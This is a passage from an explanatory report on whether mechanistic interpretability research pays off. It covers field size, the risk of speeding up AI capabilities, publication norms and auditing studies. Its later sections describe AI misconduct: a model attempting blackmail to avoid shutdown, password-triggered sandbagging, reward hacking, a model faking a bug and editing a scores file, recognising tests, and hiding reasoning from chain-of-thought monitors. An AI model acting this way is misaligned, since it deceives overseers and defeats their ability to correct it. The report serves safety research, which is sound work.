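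Segerie thought that many junior researchers were making this mistake. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects on ARENA, an advanced training course in AI safety, were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons attracted about three times as many people as its other hackathons. These figures are now mainly of historical interest and cover people choosing early projects rather than the whole field.

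*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives broader estimates, covering 67 active organisations that do technical safety research. The totals below add up the full-time equivalent staff in each category.

| Main category of the organisation | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
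| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control (limiting the damage a hostile model could do) | 11 | 2% |
| Monitoring of chains of thought | 4 | 1% |
| Everything else | 45 | 7% |

The categories are rough because each organisation falls into only one. All 40 people at Anthropic count towards interpretability, and all 30 at Google DeepMind count as mixed. Interpretability's share would fall to 14% without Anthropic and rise to 25% with Google DeepMind added. The staff numbers are partly guesswork, and several readers thought they were too low. Still, interpretability was clearly one of the larger parts of the field in 2025, though it did not dominate the field as it had the ARENA projects. About 500 more people worked on policy, governance and advocacy, the area that Segerie most wanted to see grow.

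There is less evidence about funding. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research, listed 21 technical areas in its 2025 guide and starred those where it was especially eager to spend more. The starred areas included jailbreaks, planted backdoors and tests of AI control, none of which requires explaining how a network works. The stars don't show how much money each area received. The areas also overlap. For one starred topic, alternatives to adversarial training, Open Philanthropy suggests using the features of a sparse autoencoder to keep the search for dangerous internal states realistic.

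Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research. He told Wiblin that people are drawn to the romance of understanding alien minds, that newcomers can find better tutorials than in younger areas of safety, and that they need less computing power than for most machine learning research. These reasons have little to do with lowering risk. His view carries extra weight because he leads an interpretability team and trains people to enter the field.

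He still wants more people to join the field, because he thinks that the world invests far too little in AI safety and that some people are much better suited to interpretability than to anything else. A researcher who could lower risk by three units working on evaluations might lower it by only one drafting regulation. Segerie also makes an exception for people with a strong comparative advantage in interpretability. But comparative advantage is a weaker reason not to move to evaluations, AI control or adversarial training, because that work also involves programming and running experiments on models.

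The comparison with other safety work also changes for people who would not otherwise work on safety. Segerie uses interpretability in his teaching because it is an engaging introduction to AI research, and he admits that it is very good for recruiting technical people. If some of them later move to neglected areas, interpretability will have contributed to that work. But interpretability places on a well-known research programme were so competitive in 2023 that, according to Segerie, some rejected applicants lost their motivation.

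Other safety methods also replace interpretability less completely than the strict argument assumes. Casper thought that interpretability tools could help researchers design attacks on models, and that successful attacks could help explain the models. One method can also catch what another misses. Suppose a behavioural test catches 80% of dangerous models. A second behavioural test that also catches 80% adds nothing if it misses the same models. A probe that catches only a third of the models the first test missed would raise the total to about 87%.

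This is why Nanda favours a portfolio of imperfect safeguards, but a portfolio only helps if the safeguards fail in different situations. A model that recognises a test might think differently during it, and so fool the probe as well as the test. The argument also justifies having some people work on interpretability, but it doesn't establish how many. Segerie made the same case for diversifying when he argued for moving people out of the field.

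Interpretability is also sometimes cheaper. A company can run a simple probe on every answer its model gives, whereas checking each answer with another language model might, by Nanda's account, cost 100 times as much. If the two work about equally well, the probe is the better choice by Segerie's own rule.

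## The case that success would speed up dangerous AI

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI, worries more about what happens if interpretability works, whereas most critics fear that it will achieve too little. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he supported the research and wanted the field to grow. He guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would make AI much more capable. But he expected that if researchers ever learned enough to matter for safety, their work would start to lead to serious capability improvements "before it saves us".

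An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose researchers must understand 80% of what goes on in advanced models to catch deception reliably. They now understand 20% and gain 10 percentage points a year, so their tools will be ready in six years. If dangerous AI is seven years away, that is a year early. Now suppose that once researchers pass 30%, every further 10 points also bring dangerous AI four months closer. Dangerous AI then arrives after five and a half years, when researchers understand 75%, and the tools are six months late.

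Soares did not want the research to stop, but he wanted researchers to be ready to do it in private. He thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with the capability research that companies were publishing.

Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, was more pessimistic. In *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, he argued that interpretability research would probably be dangerous on balance by default. He expected advanced systems to keep learning after training and to do much of their thinking outside the network, a problem Segerie also raised. This limits what interpretability can do for safety, but a company can still use what it learns about the network to build a better one. Leahy also thought institutions have no incentive to turn down such gains or submit to monitoring.

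Leahy traced much of the problem to a lack of coordination, so his conclusion would be weaker if regulators made companies act on what their overseers found. Anthropic has also used interpretability for oversight, by repairing an alignment test with steering. But that didn't require the company to give up anything valuable, and Leahy was worried about cases where oversight would.

### How understanding becomes capability

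In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three ways interpretability research could make AI more capable. According to a comment under *Interpretability externalities case study*, they wrote it partly because people were worried about H3, a language model design that seemed to have benefited from interpretability research.

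Interpretability research could speed up AI progress most directly if researchers change a network to make it easier to understand and find that it also performs better. In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case of this. A finding can also inspire someone else's new design, as the work on induction heads did for two papers whose writers confirmed the connection. Finally, interpretability could make debugging faster, because developers who can see whether a network has learned a concept can adjust its training without waiting to find out from its behaviour.

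Debugging is especially hard to separate from safety. Before OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, the company's expert testers noticed that something felt off. Goodfire argues that good interpretability tools might have let them trace that impression to its cause. This would have made the model safer and saved OpenAI from releasing a faulty product. Developers could use the same tools to find out why a model is bad at chemistry.

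Researchers can also take what they know from interpretability into capability work, which restrictions on publishing would not prevent. In the discussion of *A rocket interpretability analogy* (2024), a commenter argued that interpretability is the part of alignment research that best prepares people for ordinary machine learning jobs, and that many young researchers choose it partly for this reason. Another commenter doubted that Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers in the hope of moving them to capability work later. Both could be right, because people can change jobs without their employer having planned it.

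### Whether both kinds of usefulness rise together

Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability's potential to advance capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. If so, its small number of capability gains by 2023 was not very reassuring, because the tools may have been too weak to help with either.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher whom they consulted, gave a reason to expect the link. He thought alignment probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that is roughly as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He doubted that today's designs are anywhere near the best that current hardware and data allow, because engineers found them mostly through poorly informed guesswork. He thought someone who understood language models well enough to write one by hand could probably improve them a great deal.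 A commenter on the same post compared this to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into knowledge for building reactors and knowledge for building bombs.

Proportionality alone does not make success harmful. If a little progress does three units of good and one of harm, ten times as much progress does thirty units of good and ten of harm, so the net benefit grows from two units to twenty. Soares's conclusion also depends on most of the safety benefit arriving late. In the invented example, the tools are worth nothing for safety until researchers understand 80% of the model. If tools that catch only some deceptive models are already valuable, as Nanda assumes in his portfolio of imperfect safeguards, an early capability gain is less likely to outweigh their benefit. But proportionality would still make it hard to find a topic that is very useful for safety and useless for everything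 else.

Hobbhahn had earlier argued in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022) that interpretability helps safety more than capabilities, using a distinction from pandemic prevention. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses helps defenders without giving attackers much, whereas making a deadlier virus to study it creates a new danger immediately and a cure only if the research succeeds. He thought interpretability was more like the vaccine. If a tool reveals that a model is dangerous, the developer can switch the model off immediately, but someone who wants a more capable model still has to design the improvement. Capability researchers can also make progress without understanding a model, by changing it and seeing whether its score goes up. Nobody can check for deception that way, since a deceptive model would score well.

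This is a good argument when the tools work. But it assumes that the developer can trust the result of an audit and will act on it, and these are two of the steps most likely to fail. A capability researcher can use a much less reliable tool, because testing the model will usually reveal whether an idea for improving it was wrong.

Trial and error may also become less attractive. A commenter on Soares's post had doubted that interpretability leads to better models, because most advances apart from scale seemed to come from tinkering with designs. Someone then pointed out that tinkering gets more expensive as models grow, so researchers may look for ideas elsewhere. In the rocket discussion, another commenter agreed that better interpretability would probably help capabilities eventually, but was unsure whether it would help more than working on capabilities directly. If it helped less, capability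 researchers would have little reason to switch to it, although they could still use whatever safety researchers published.

By 2026 at least one company, Goodfire, was planning to use the same interpretability method to help models learn more from each training example and to make them better aligned. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* points out that a single training example changes a model in many ways. For example, training a model on arithmetic written in the voice of a pirate makes it better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses the features of a sparse autoencoder to break the change down into labelled parts, and wants developers to be able to keep the improvement in arithmetic and discard the pirate voice.

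The essay describes a long-term plan with some early results, so it does not show that both benefits will arrive. Its writer insists that Goodfire is not trying to build a general superintelligence, but a method that gets more learning out of the same data would be useful to anyone who is trying to build one. Investors evidently see value in Goodfire. The company announced the plan along with $150 million in new funding at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two Goodfire leaders on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

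Some capability gains might be welcome. Hobbhahn and Chan imagined a breakthrough on superposition that made language models cheaper to run and easier to understand. A world with such models might be safer than one whose models reached the same ability through scale and guesswork. But they feared that other developers would quickly modify the new design by trial and error until it was hard to understand again. James Payor added in a comment on their post that people may not understand a system even if each of its components is understandable.

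### Three ways to limit the harm

Soares proposed a network of people from different organisations who promise not to use their findings to advance the most capable AI, and who share everything with one another. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) likewise suggests sharing some work only with selected people and groups. It compares this to keeping smallpox samples in a few secure laboratories for science, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Ideas are harder to lock up than samples, because anyone who has seen an idea can remember it and use it elsewhere.

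Hobbhahn and Chan wanted researchers to decide case by case whether to publish. A researcher with a fundamental insight into how networks work would first show it to a few trusted people, since it could lead to big changes in how developers design or train models. Probes carry less risk because they rarely suggest a better design. Finding another circuit of a familiar kind carries very little risk, so that work can go to a conference. They urged caution in doubtful cases because nobody can take an idea back once it is on the internet. They also warned that a few findings probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so five harmless publications are weak evidence that a major one will be harmless too.

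This advice is hard to reconcile with Hobbhahn's earlier essay, in which he saw a clearer safety advantage in general methods than in detailed studies of a single phenomenon. A discovery can do far more good than harm and still do a lot of harm because it is so important. If researchers hold back work according to how much harm it could do, they will often hold back what other safety researchers most need.

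The third remedy is to choose safer topics. Casper thought that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it. Nanda made nearly the same point, and thought that choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it. He suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capability researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. This test would rule out a trick that only improves performance, but not the basic insights that worried Bushnaq, because those do add to understanding.

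### Why the researchers disagreed about publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan published the opinions of five researchers, of whom Richard Ngo was the least worried. He thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work, and ranked the risk low among things to worry about. He suspected that people who objected were following a rule against ever advancing capabilities rather than estimating the consequences.

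Casper questioned whether interpretability is a special case, since any basic research on machine learning raises the same concern. He also disputed the evidence, arguing that most methods that make a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse, and that researchers should be especially willing to publish those methods. He thought that much of mechanistic interpretability might not matter to engineers either way. If people had to work on something risky, he wanted them to have no financial stake in its success.

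Nanda expected that if researchers really came to understand models, the benefits to safety and capabilities would be correlated. He still opposed secrecy, because he thought getting good at interpretability was crucial and that a field of any size would have to include academics who are excited about capabilities. He thought "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard. Interpretability seemed to him far better on balance than most capability research, but that is a low bar, because a safety researcher would usually be choosing between interpretability and other safety work.

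Bushnaq drew the opposite conclusion from a similar forecast. He argued that if success would be dangerous, researchers should set up trusted channels and confidentiality agreements now, because setting them up later would take time when it was scarcest. Soares said that if he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large community whose members shared findings freely with each other but not with anyone else.

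Nanda, Bushnaq and Soares agreed on much of what success would bring, but differed on whether the field could become less open to prepare for it without too much harm. Researchers have still not come close to writing a good language model by hand, so nobody has yet had to decide this under the conditions Bushnaq described.

### What secrecy would cost

The commenter 1a3orn thought that Soares underestimated the downside because he pictured interpretability as a search for a few big insights. Much of the work is building tools, and tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults. PyTorch, which many researchers use to build neural networks, improved this way. 1a3orn would accept AI capabilities being six months further along in five years if everyone could by then easily look inside their models, and did. That trade is reasonable unless safety researchers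 would have needed those six months to finish something essential.

Secrecy also makes recruiting harder. Hobbhahn and Chan noted that newcomers get noticed through their publications and that academics need publications for their careers. Publishing also makes researchers check their work more carefully and lets others correct it. A commenter from the University of Melbourne pointed out that academics will publish something in any case, and preferred that they publish interpretability research rather than capability research.

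Payor thought people overestimated these benefits. He admired Anthropic's early work on circuits in language models but thought publishing it had probably been quite harmful, because work that excites safety researchers also excites people who want to build better models. He preferred invitation-only workshops. Another commenter argued that because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, the same help speeds up interpretability proportionally much more. But the same imbalance means that most readers of a widely shared paper will be capability researchers.

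In the invented example, suppose secrecy prevents every capability gain but slows interpretability from 10 points a year to 8. The tools then take seven and a half years and dangerous AI takes seven, so the tools are again six months late. If researchers publish freely for the first year, until they understand 30%, and only then keep their work secret, the delay falls to three months. This is roughly the timing Soares had in mind. Secrecy from the start would bring the tools in time only if it slowed the research by less than about 14%.

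Nobody has measured how much publishing norms slow capability research. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post guessed that they could change its speed by about 10%, and the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. The other person in the exchange agreed that norms could matter a good deal, but expected these particular ones to harm safety more than they helped it.

### What companies publish and withhold

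Companies have become more secretive, mainly for commercial reasons. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and one doubted that the company would now release the papers that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocks some papers entirely. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that it also held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly.

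These restrictions apply to AI research in general, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in the same year. Anthropic published its Jacobian lens in 2026. Goodfire expects to release a substantial amount of its work on shaping training, and in June 2026 it published a method for predicting, before training begins, what a model will learn from its data. None of these companies seems to have a public rule on when to withhold interpretability findings that might speed up AI.

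CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a summary of a TIME article, describes how companies increasingly restrict access to their most capable models, such as Claude Mythos, because people could misuse them in cybersecurity or biology. This shows that companies can hold something back when they see a danger, but in this case the danger comes from outsiders.

Much of the danger from an interpretability finding comes from inside the company that made it. If the company keeps the finding from its competitors, its own engineers can still use it to build a more capable model, while safety researchers elsewhere cannot use it. Soares's network would instead share the finding across companies and keep it away from capability work. That would be especially hard for researchers who work beside the people building the models. In 2023, commenters disagreed about how much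 pressure working in that setting put on Anthropic's interpretability team. One expected the team to choose its research almost freely. Another thought that people naturally want to produce work that excites their colleagues, and that what most excited people at Anthropic was closely connected to better capabilities.

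## Does looking inside a model add to testing its behaviour?

An interpretability finding that might speed up AI is easier to justify if it also reveals a danger that overseers would otherwise have missed. To find out how often that happens, researchers can give several investigators the same model and let only some of them look at its activations. The researchers need to know what the investigators should find, so most of these studies use models with a deliberately planted fault.

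### Games with planted faults

In a 2025 game of this kind, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and then trained it not to admit this. Four teams with different access to the model searched for its objective without knowing what it was. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger study built on the same idea.

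This is weak evidence for interpretability, because the training documents that investigators could search also revealed the objective. The same project introduced a technique that needs no activations, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. That message can reveal things the model has learned to hide when it speaks as an assistant. With only four teams, skill or luck could also explain who succeeded. Nobody can repeat the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

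Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder game, mostly with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, which matters because developers decide how many safeguards a model needs partly by testing what it can do. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd, harmless habits meant to mislead a second team of three or four people, who had to identify which models were sandbagging.

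In the first round, the investigators had a total of 160 working hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly: they caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging. Tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average.

The probes were more informative than the behavioural methods, because they correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many of the tests. But the harmless habits also triggered them, and the investigators could not tell which readings to trust. In the second round, the investigators had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought both sandbaggers back to full performance, and this did not require understanding the weights. But honest models sometimes improved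 too, and the investigators still got only two out of five right.

Internal access therefore added some information, but less than a simple round of training did. Taylor and colleagues recommended such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. After the game, when they knew the answers, they also tried sparse autoencoders and other methods, and found no strong evidence that these would have let the investigators win.

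### An automated auditor

An AI agent can repeat a search as often as researchers like, because it keeps no memory of the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used one to compare 13 sets of tools on 56 models, running 16 searches for each combination of tools and model, or more than 11,000 in all. They made the models by planting one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. The behaviours ranged from mild ones, such as flattering every user, to more worrying ones, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

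The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways. A model learned it from either example conversations or documents describing it, then went through one of two kinds of training against confessing. The agent, running on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned the model and made ten guesses. A search succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
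|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue a piece of raw text, with a second AI model supplying varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tricks without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

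The five tools that used activations all did worse than the best behavioural tools. They were most useful on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

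One model had a planted bias against regulating AI. In one version, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 searches using ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder, which drew its attention to features for regulation and criticism of government. Two of the behavioural tools did better still, succeeding in 15 of 16 searches. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that used activations helped the agent find this. The agent did find it in 14 or 15 of 16 searches when it had the model write the user's messages, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

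The comparison does not show that activations contain less information than behaviour. The behavioural tricks were no better than chat until a second AI model supplied varied inputs for them. The sparse autoencoder was applied only to activations from 50 general prompts, which may have had little to do with the planted fault. The agent also missed some good clues. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, and the autoencoder found features for the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent, or a person, might have followed the clue.

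The best behavioural tools also need more access than most chatbot users have, because the auditor has to control the first words of an answer or remove the chat format. An outside auditor restricted to ordinary chat would therefore score closer to 35% than to 58%. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

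### Probes in a commercial product

The strongest evidence that internal access is useful comes from the more ordinary task of spotting users who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models that read the same prompts and judged whether they were harmful. This work helped Google DeepMind deploy such probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

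They tested the probes on prompts unlike those in the training data. Some contained close to a million tokens (words or parts of words), mostly code, with a harmful request somewhere in the text. The overall error below is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all prompts are harmless.

| Monitor | Overall error | Missed in very long prompts | Missed when spread over several messages | Missed when disguised as part of a story |
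|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6% | 14% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13% | 21% | 34% |
| The probe chosen for further study | 2.64% | 3% | 26% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55% | 27% | 42% |
| A simple linear probe | 6.18% | 99% | 63% | 48% |

Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their full results Flash and Pro slightly outperform every probe. The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averaged over every token, so a short harmful request hardly changed the result. The better probe takes its score from the most suspicious stretch of text.

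The probes' main advantage is cost. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so checking them costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having Flash read the prompt. This is a far bigger saving than the factor of 100 Nanda mentioned. The researchers also combined the two methods, so that the probe decided clear cases and Flash judged the uncertain ones. The combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although these figures are very uncertain.

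Other methods could therefore reach the same verdicts, but a company might not be willing to pay for them on every prompt, so the probes do contribute to safety. Their success doesn't tell us much about deception, however. Experts can write and label thousands of examples of people asking for help with cyberattacks, but nobody has a comparable collection of real cases in which an advanced model hid its aims. As in Google DeepMind's earlier comparison of probes with sparse autoencoders, the successful tool is simple and explains very little. The new probes also did little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

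### Models that recognise tests

Internal access may matter more when a model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with that model in 2025, describes experiments in which suppressing the model's internal signs of detecting a test raised its rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%. Anthropic has since made similar analyses a regular part of its system cards.

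In 2026, Anthropic suppressed these signs in Claude Opus 4.6 during tests of deception, flattery and knowledge of biology, among others. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, but most other results hardly changed. Anthropic suggested two explanations: Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by noticing that something looks staged, in which case it would do the same with real users. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought it should not be very difficult to find out which is true. He also reported that steering made the model mention tests less but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them. If so, the steered model may still have been adjusting its behaviour to the tests.

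Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* says the company looked for unspoken awareness in the model's activations, then checked whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the same card, an automated system also used sparse autoencoder features to scan samples of the model's training for signs of deception, cheating and distress. This is a sensible use of the tool because people cannot read every transcript, and it is better for finding things to check than for drawing conclusions.

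Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Analyses of the model's internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anyone who read the transcripts could have found the actions, but the internal evidence adds information about motive. This matters because a developer would fix a careless model differently from one that knowingly breaks rules.

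*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that tests of another Claude model still underestimate how often it recognises that it is being tested, and that monitors miss any reasoning it does not write down. Many of the evaluators also came from the same family of models, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

### Concepts that a model has not written down

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described the Jacobian lens, the tool that found the unspoken concept "spider", and applied it to several of Anthropic's audits. The lens estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate

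*J = average of ∂h′/∂h*

where *h* is the list of activations in that layer at one position in the text, and *h′* is the list in the final layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in *h* would change *h′*. They average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts, so that the result reflects what the model generally tends to say rather than what it happens to say in one context. Multiplying *h* by *J*, and applying the model's own last step for turning activations into words, gives a ranked list of words.

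In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words connected with tests and fiction, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

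| | Unaltered model | With the directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Sonnet 4.5 usually wrote that it was being tested, so the researchers didn't need the lens to discover that it recognised the test. But reading its output would not have let them remove that recognition and see what happened. The unaltered model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, which would normally suggest a rate below 1.7% if the runs were independent. With the directions removed, the model attempted it in 7% of runs, though it still refused in the large majority, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. A more realistic scenario might have produced the same result without access to activations, if someone could have built one that convinced the model.

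In other cases, the lens mainly explained misbehaviour that was already visible. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a fault in the core of an operating system, it decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, and then "fake" before any similar word appeared in its text. In another test, the model was supposed to improve a program's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and the lens showed "manipulation". A careful reader of the transcripts would have caught both frauds, but the words from the lens make honest mistakes a less likely explanation.

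The lens came closer to finding something new in two models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. On ordinary prompts that triggered no bad behaviour, it showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit its scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in one prone to writing malicious code. An auditor who had not yet found a prompt that triggers the bad behaviour would at least have had a reason to keep looking.

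Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all scheming would show up this way. The lens covers only concepts that the model could express as a single token, and a model that has practised some misbehaviour enough may do it automatically, without using these concepts. Examples chosen from audits also cannot show how often words like "fake" and "trick" appear when nothing is wrong, which auditors would need to know before treating such a word as an alarm.

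### Reading the chain of thought

Reading what a model writes before it answers takes much less work than looking inside it. In 2023 Segerie thought it more likely than not that developers could prevent hidden plans by keeping models' reasoning in plain English. If he had been right, there would be little left for interpretability to find. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that by mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers had signed a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

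In early 2026, OpenAI introduced CoT-Control, a set of tests of how well models can control their written reasoning on request, and found that models struggled to do it. This was reassuring because a model that cannot control its written reasoning probably cannot use it to mislead a monitor.

GPT-6 Astra changed this in September. The tests pair a question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares reasoning of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens). Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, a user told Astra not to think about the question. It filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly.

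Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold in length, measured by how long they would take a person. OpenAI does not plan to let customers turn reasoning off completely, but Astra often writes very little anyway. This is the main reason monitors that read its reasoning missed more than they did with Sol. Most of the gap disappeared when Astra reasoned at length. The gap remained in two kinds of test because Astra gave plausible reasons for its answer that did not mention what had influenced it.

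Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra was worse at disguising some forbidden actions. In a simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks, Astra took roughly half as many seriously misaligned actions as Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. The more worrying results mostly come from tests in which researchers told Astra to avoid detection.

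But that last comparison relies on behaviour, and Astra seems to recognise tests more often than Sol. In the simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 41.1% of samples in its own tests, and in 50.6% when Astra reasoned for as long as possible. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Astra still did better when OpenAI looked only at cases in which neither model had mentioned a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

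Future models may be even harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that can pass its activations through the same layers several times before producing a word. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* gives a "very high" chance that within a year this kind of monitoring will no longer serve its current purpose.

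### More room for internal tools

An internal tool becomes more valuable when other monitors get worse, even if the tool itself has not improved. Let *c* be the share of dangerous plans that overseers catch by reading actions and reasoning, and *i* the share of the remaining plans that an internal tool would catch. The tool raises the total share caught by *(1 − c) × i*. With invented values of 90% for *c* and 30% for *i*, it adds 3 percentage points. If *c* falls to 50% and *i* stays the same, it adds 15.

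This assumes that *i* stays the same, which may not hold. A probe trained on models that reason at length could fail on a model that writes hardly anything. The Jacobian lens might share a weakness with reading the chain of thought, because it looks for concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues found that models can deliberately hold a concept in mind while writing about something else, though they are worse at keeping one out. When researchers told a model not to think about something and it failed, the lens showed the word "damn". If later models get better at controlling their activations, as Astra did with its writing, *i* could fall along with *c*.

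OpenAI is investigating ways to monitor activations but does not present them as a working replacement for reading models' reasoning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) concludes only that it is important to develop other ways of auditing models.

OpenAI expects a record of a model's actions to be enough to detect many destructive ones, such as deleting data or disabling a monitor, without internal tools. Sandbagging is much harder to detect this way because a deliberate failure can look exactly like an honest one. Internal evidence could contribute most here, but the investigators in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game accused every honest model.

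### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults let researchers score an audit, but nobody knows whether they are easier or harder to find than natural ones. They could be easier because a short round of extra training changes only a small part of the model, in ways that interpretability tools can often read. A fault that developed gradually during the main training might be spread more widely. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the success rate depended heavily on how they planted the fault, averaging 51.3% on their easiest group of models and 22.2% on their hardest. They could not tell which group is more like a future model whose fault arose naturally.

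Natural faults could also be easier to find. The sandbaggers in the British game had learned to underperform directly, so they did not need to reason about it. A model that sandbagged for its own purposes might write the plan down, or have a clear internal concept of what it was doing. But it might also detect the investigators' methods and adapt.

Another weakness of the automated audits is that every model had a fault, and the agent could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. In a real audit, the developer does not know whether the model has a fault, so a tool that always produces ten suspicions would be of little use. Taylor and colleagues included honest models, and their results suggest that false alarms may be as big a problem as missed faults.

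A better experiment would use faults that nobody planted. Companies could keep early versions of models that later caused trouble in real use, along with versions that did not, and give them to auditors who do not know their history. The auditors would be divided at random into three groups:

- One group would test behaviour and read the chain of thought.
- Another would do the same and also use the activations.
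- The last would have no access to activations but would get extra time and computing power for behavioural tests, worth as much as the interpretability work.

Each group would write down its predictions before learning the outcome, and would lose points for predicting faults that never appeared. Without the third group, a success for interpretability might only show that more work finds more faults. The models must also not have been trained against the same internal tools, since they might have learned to evade them.

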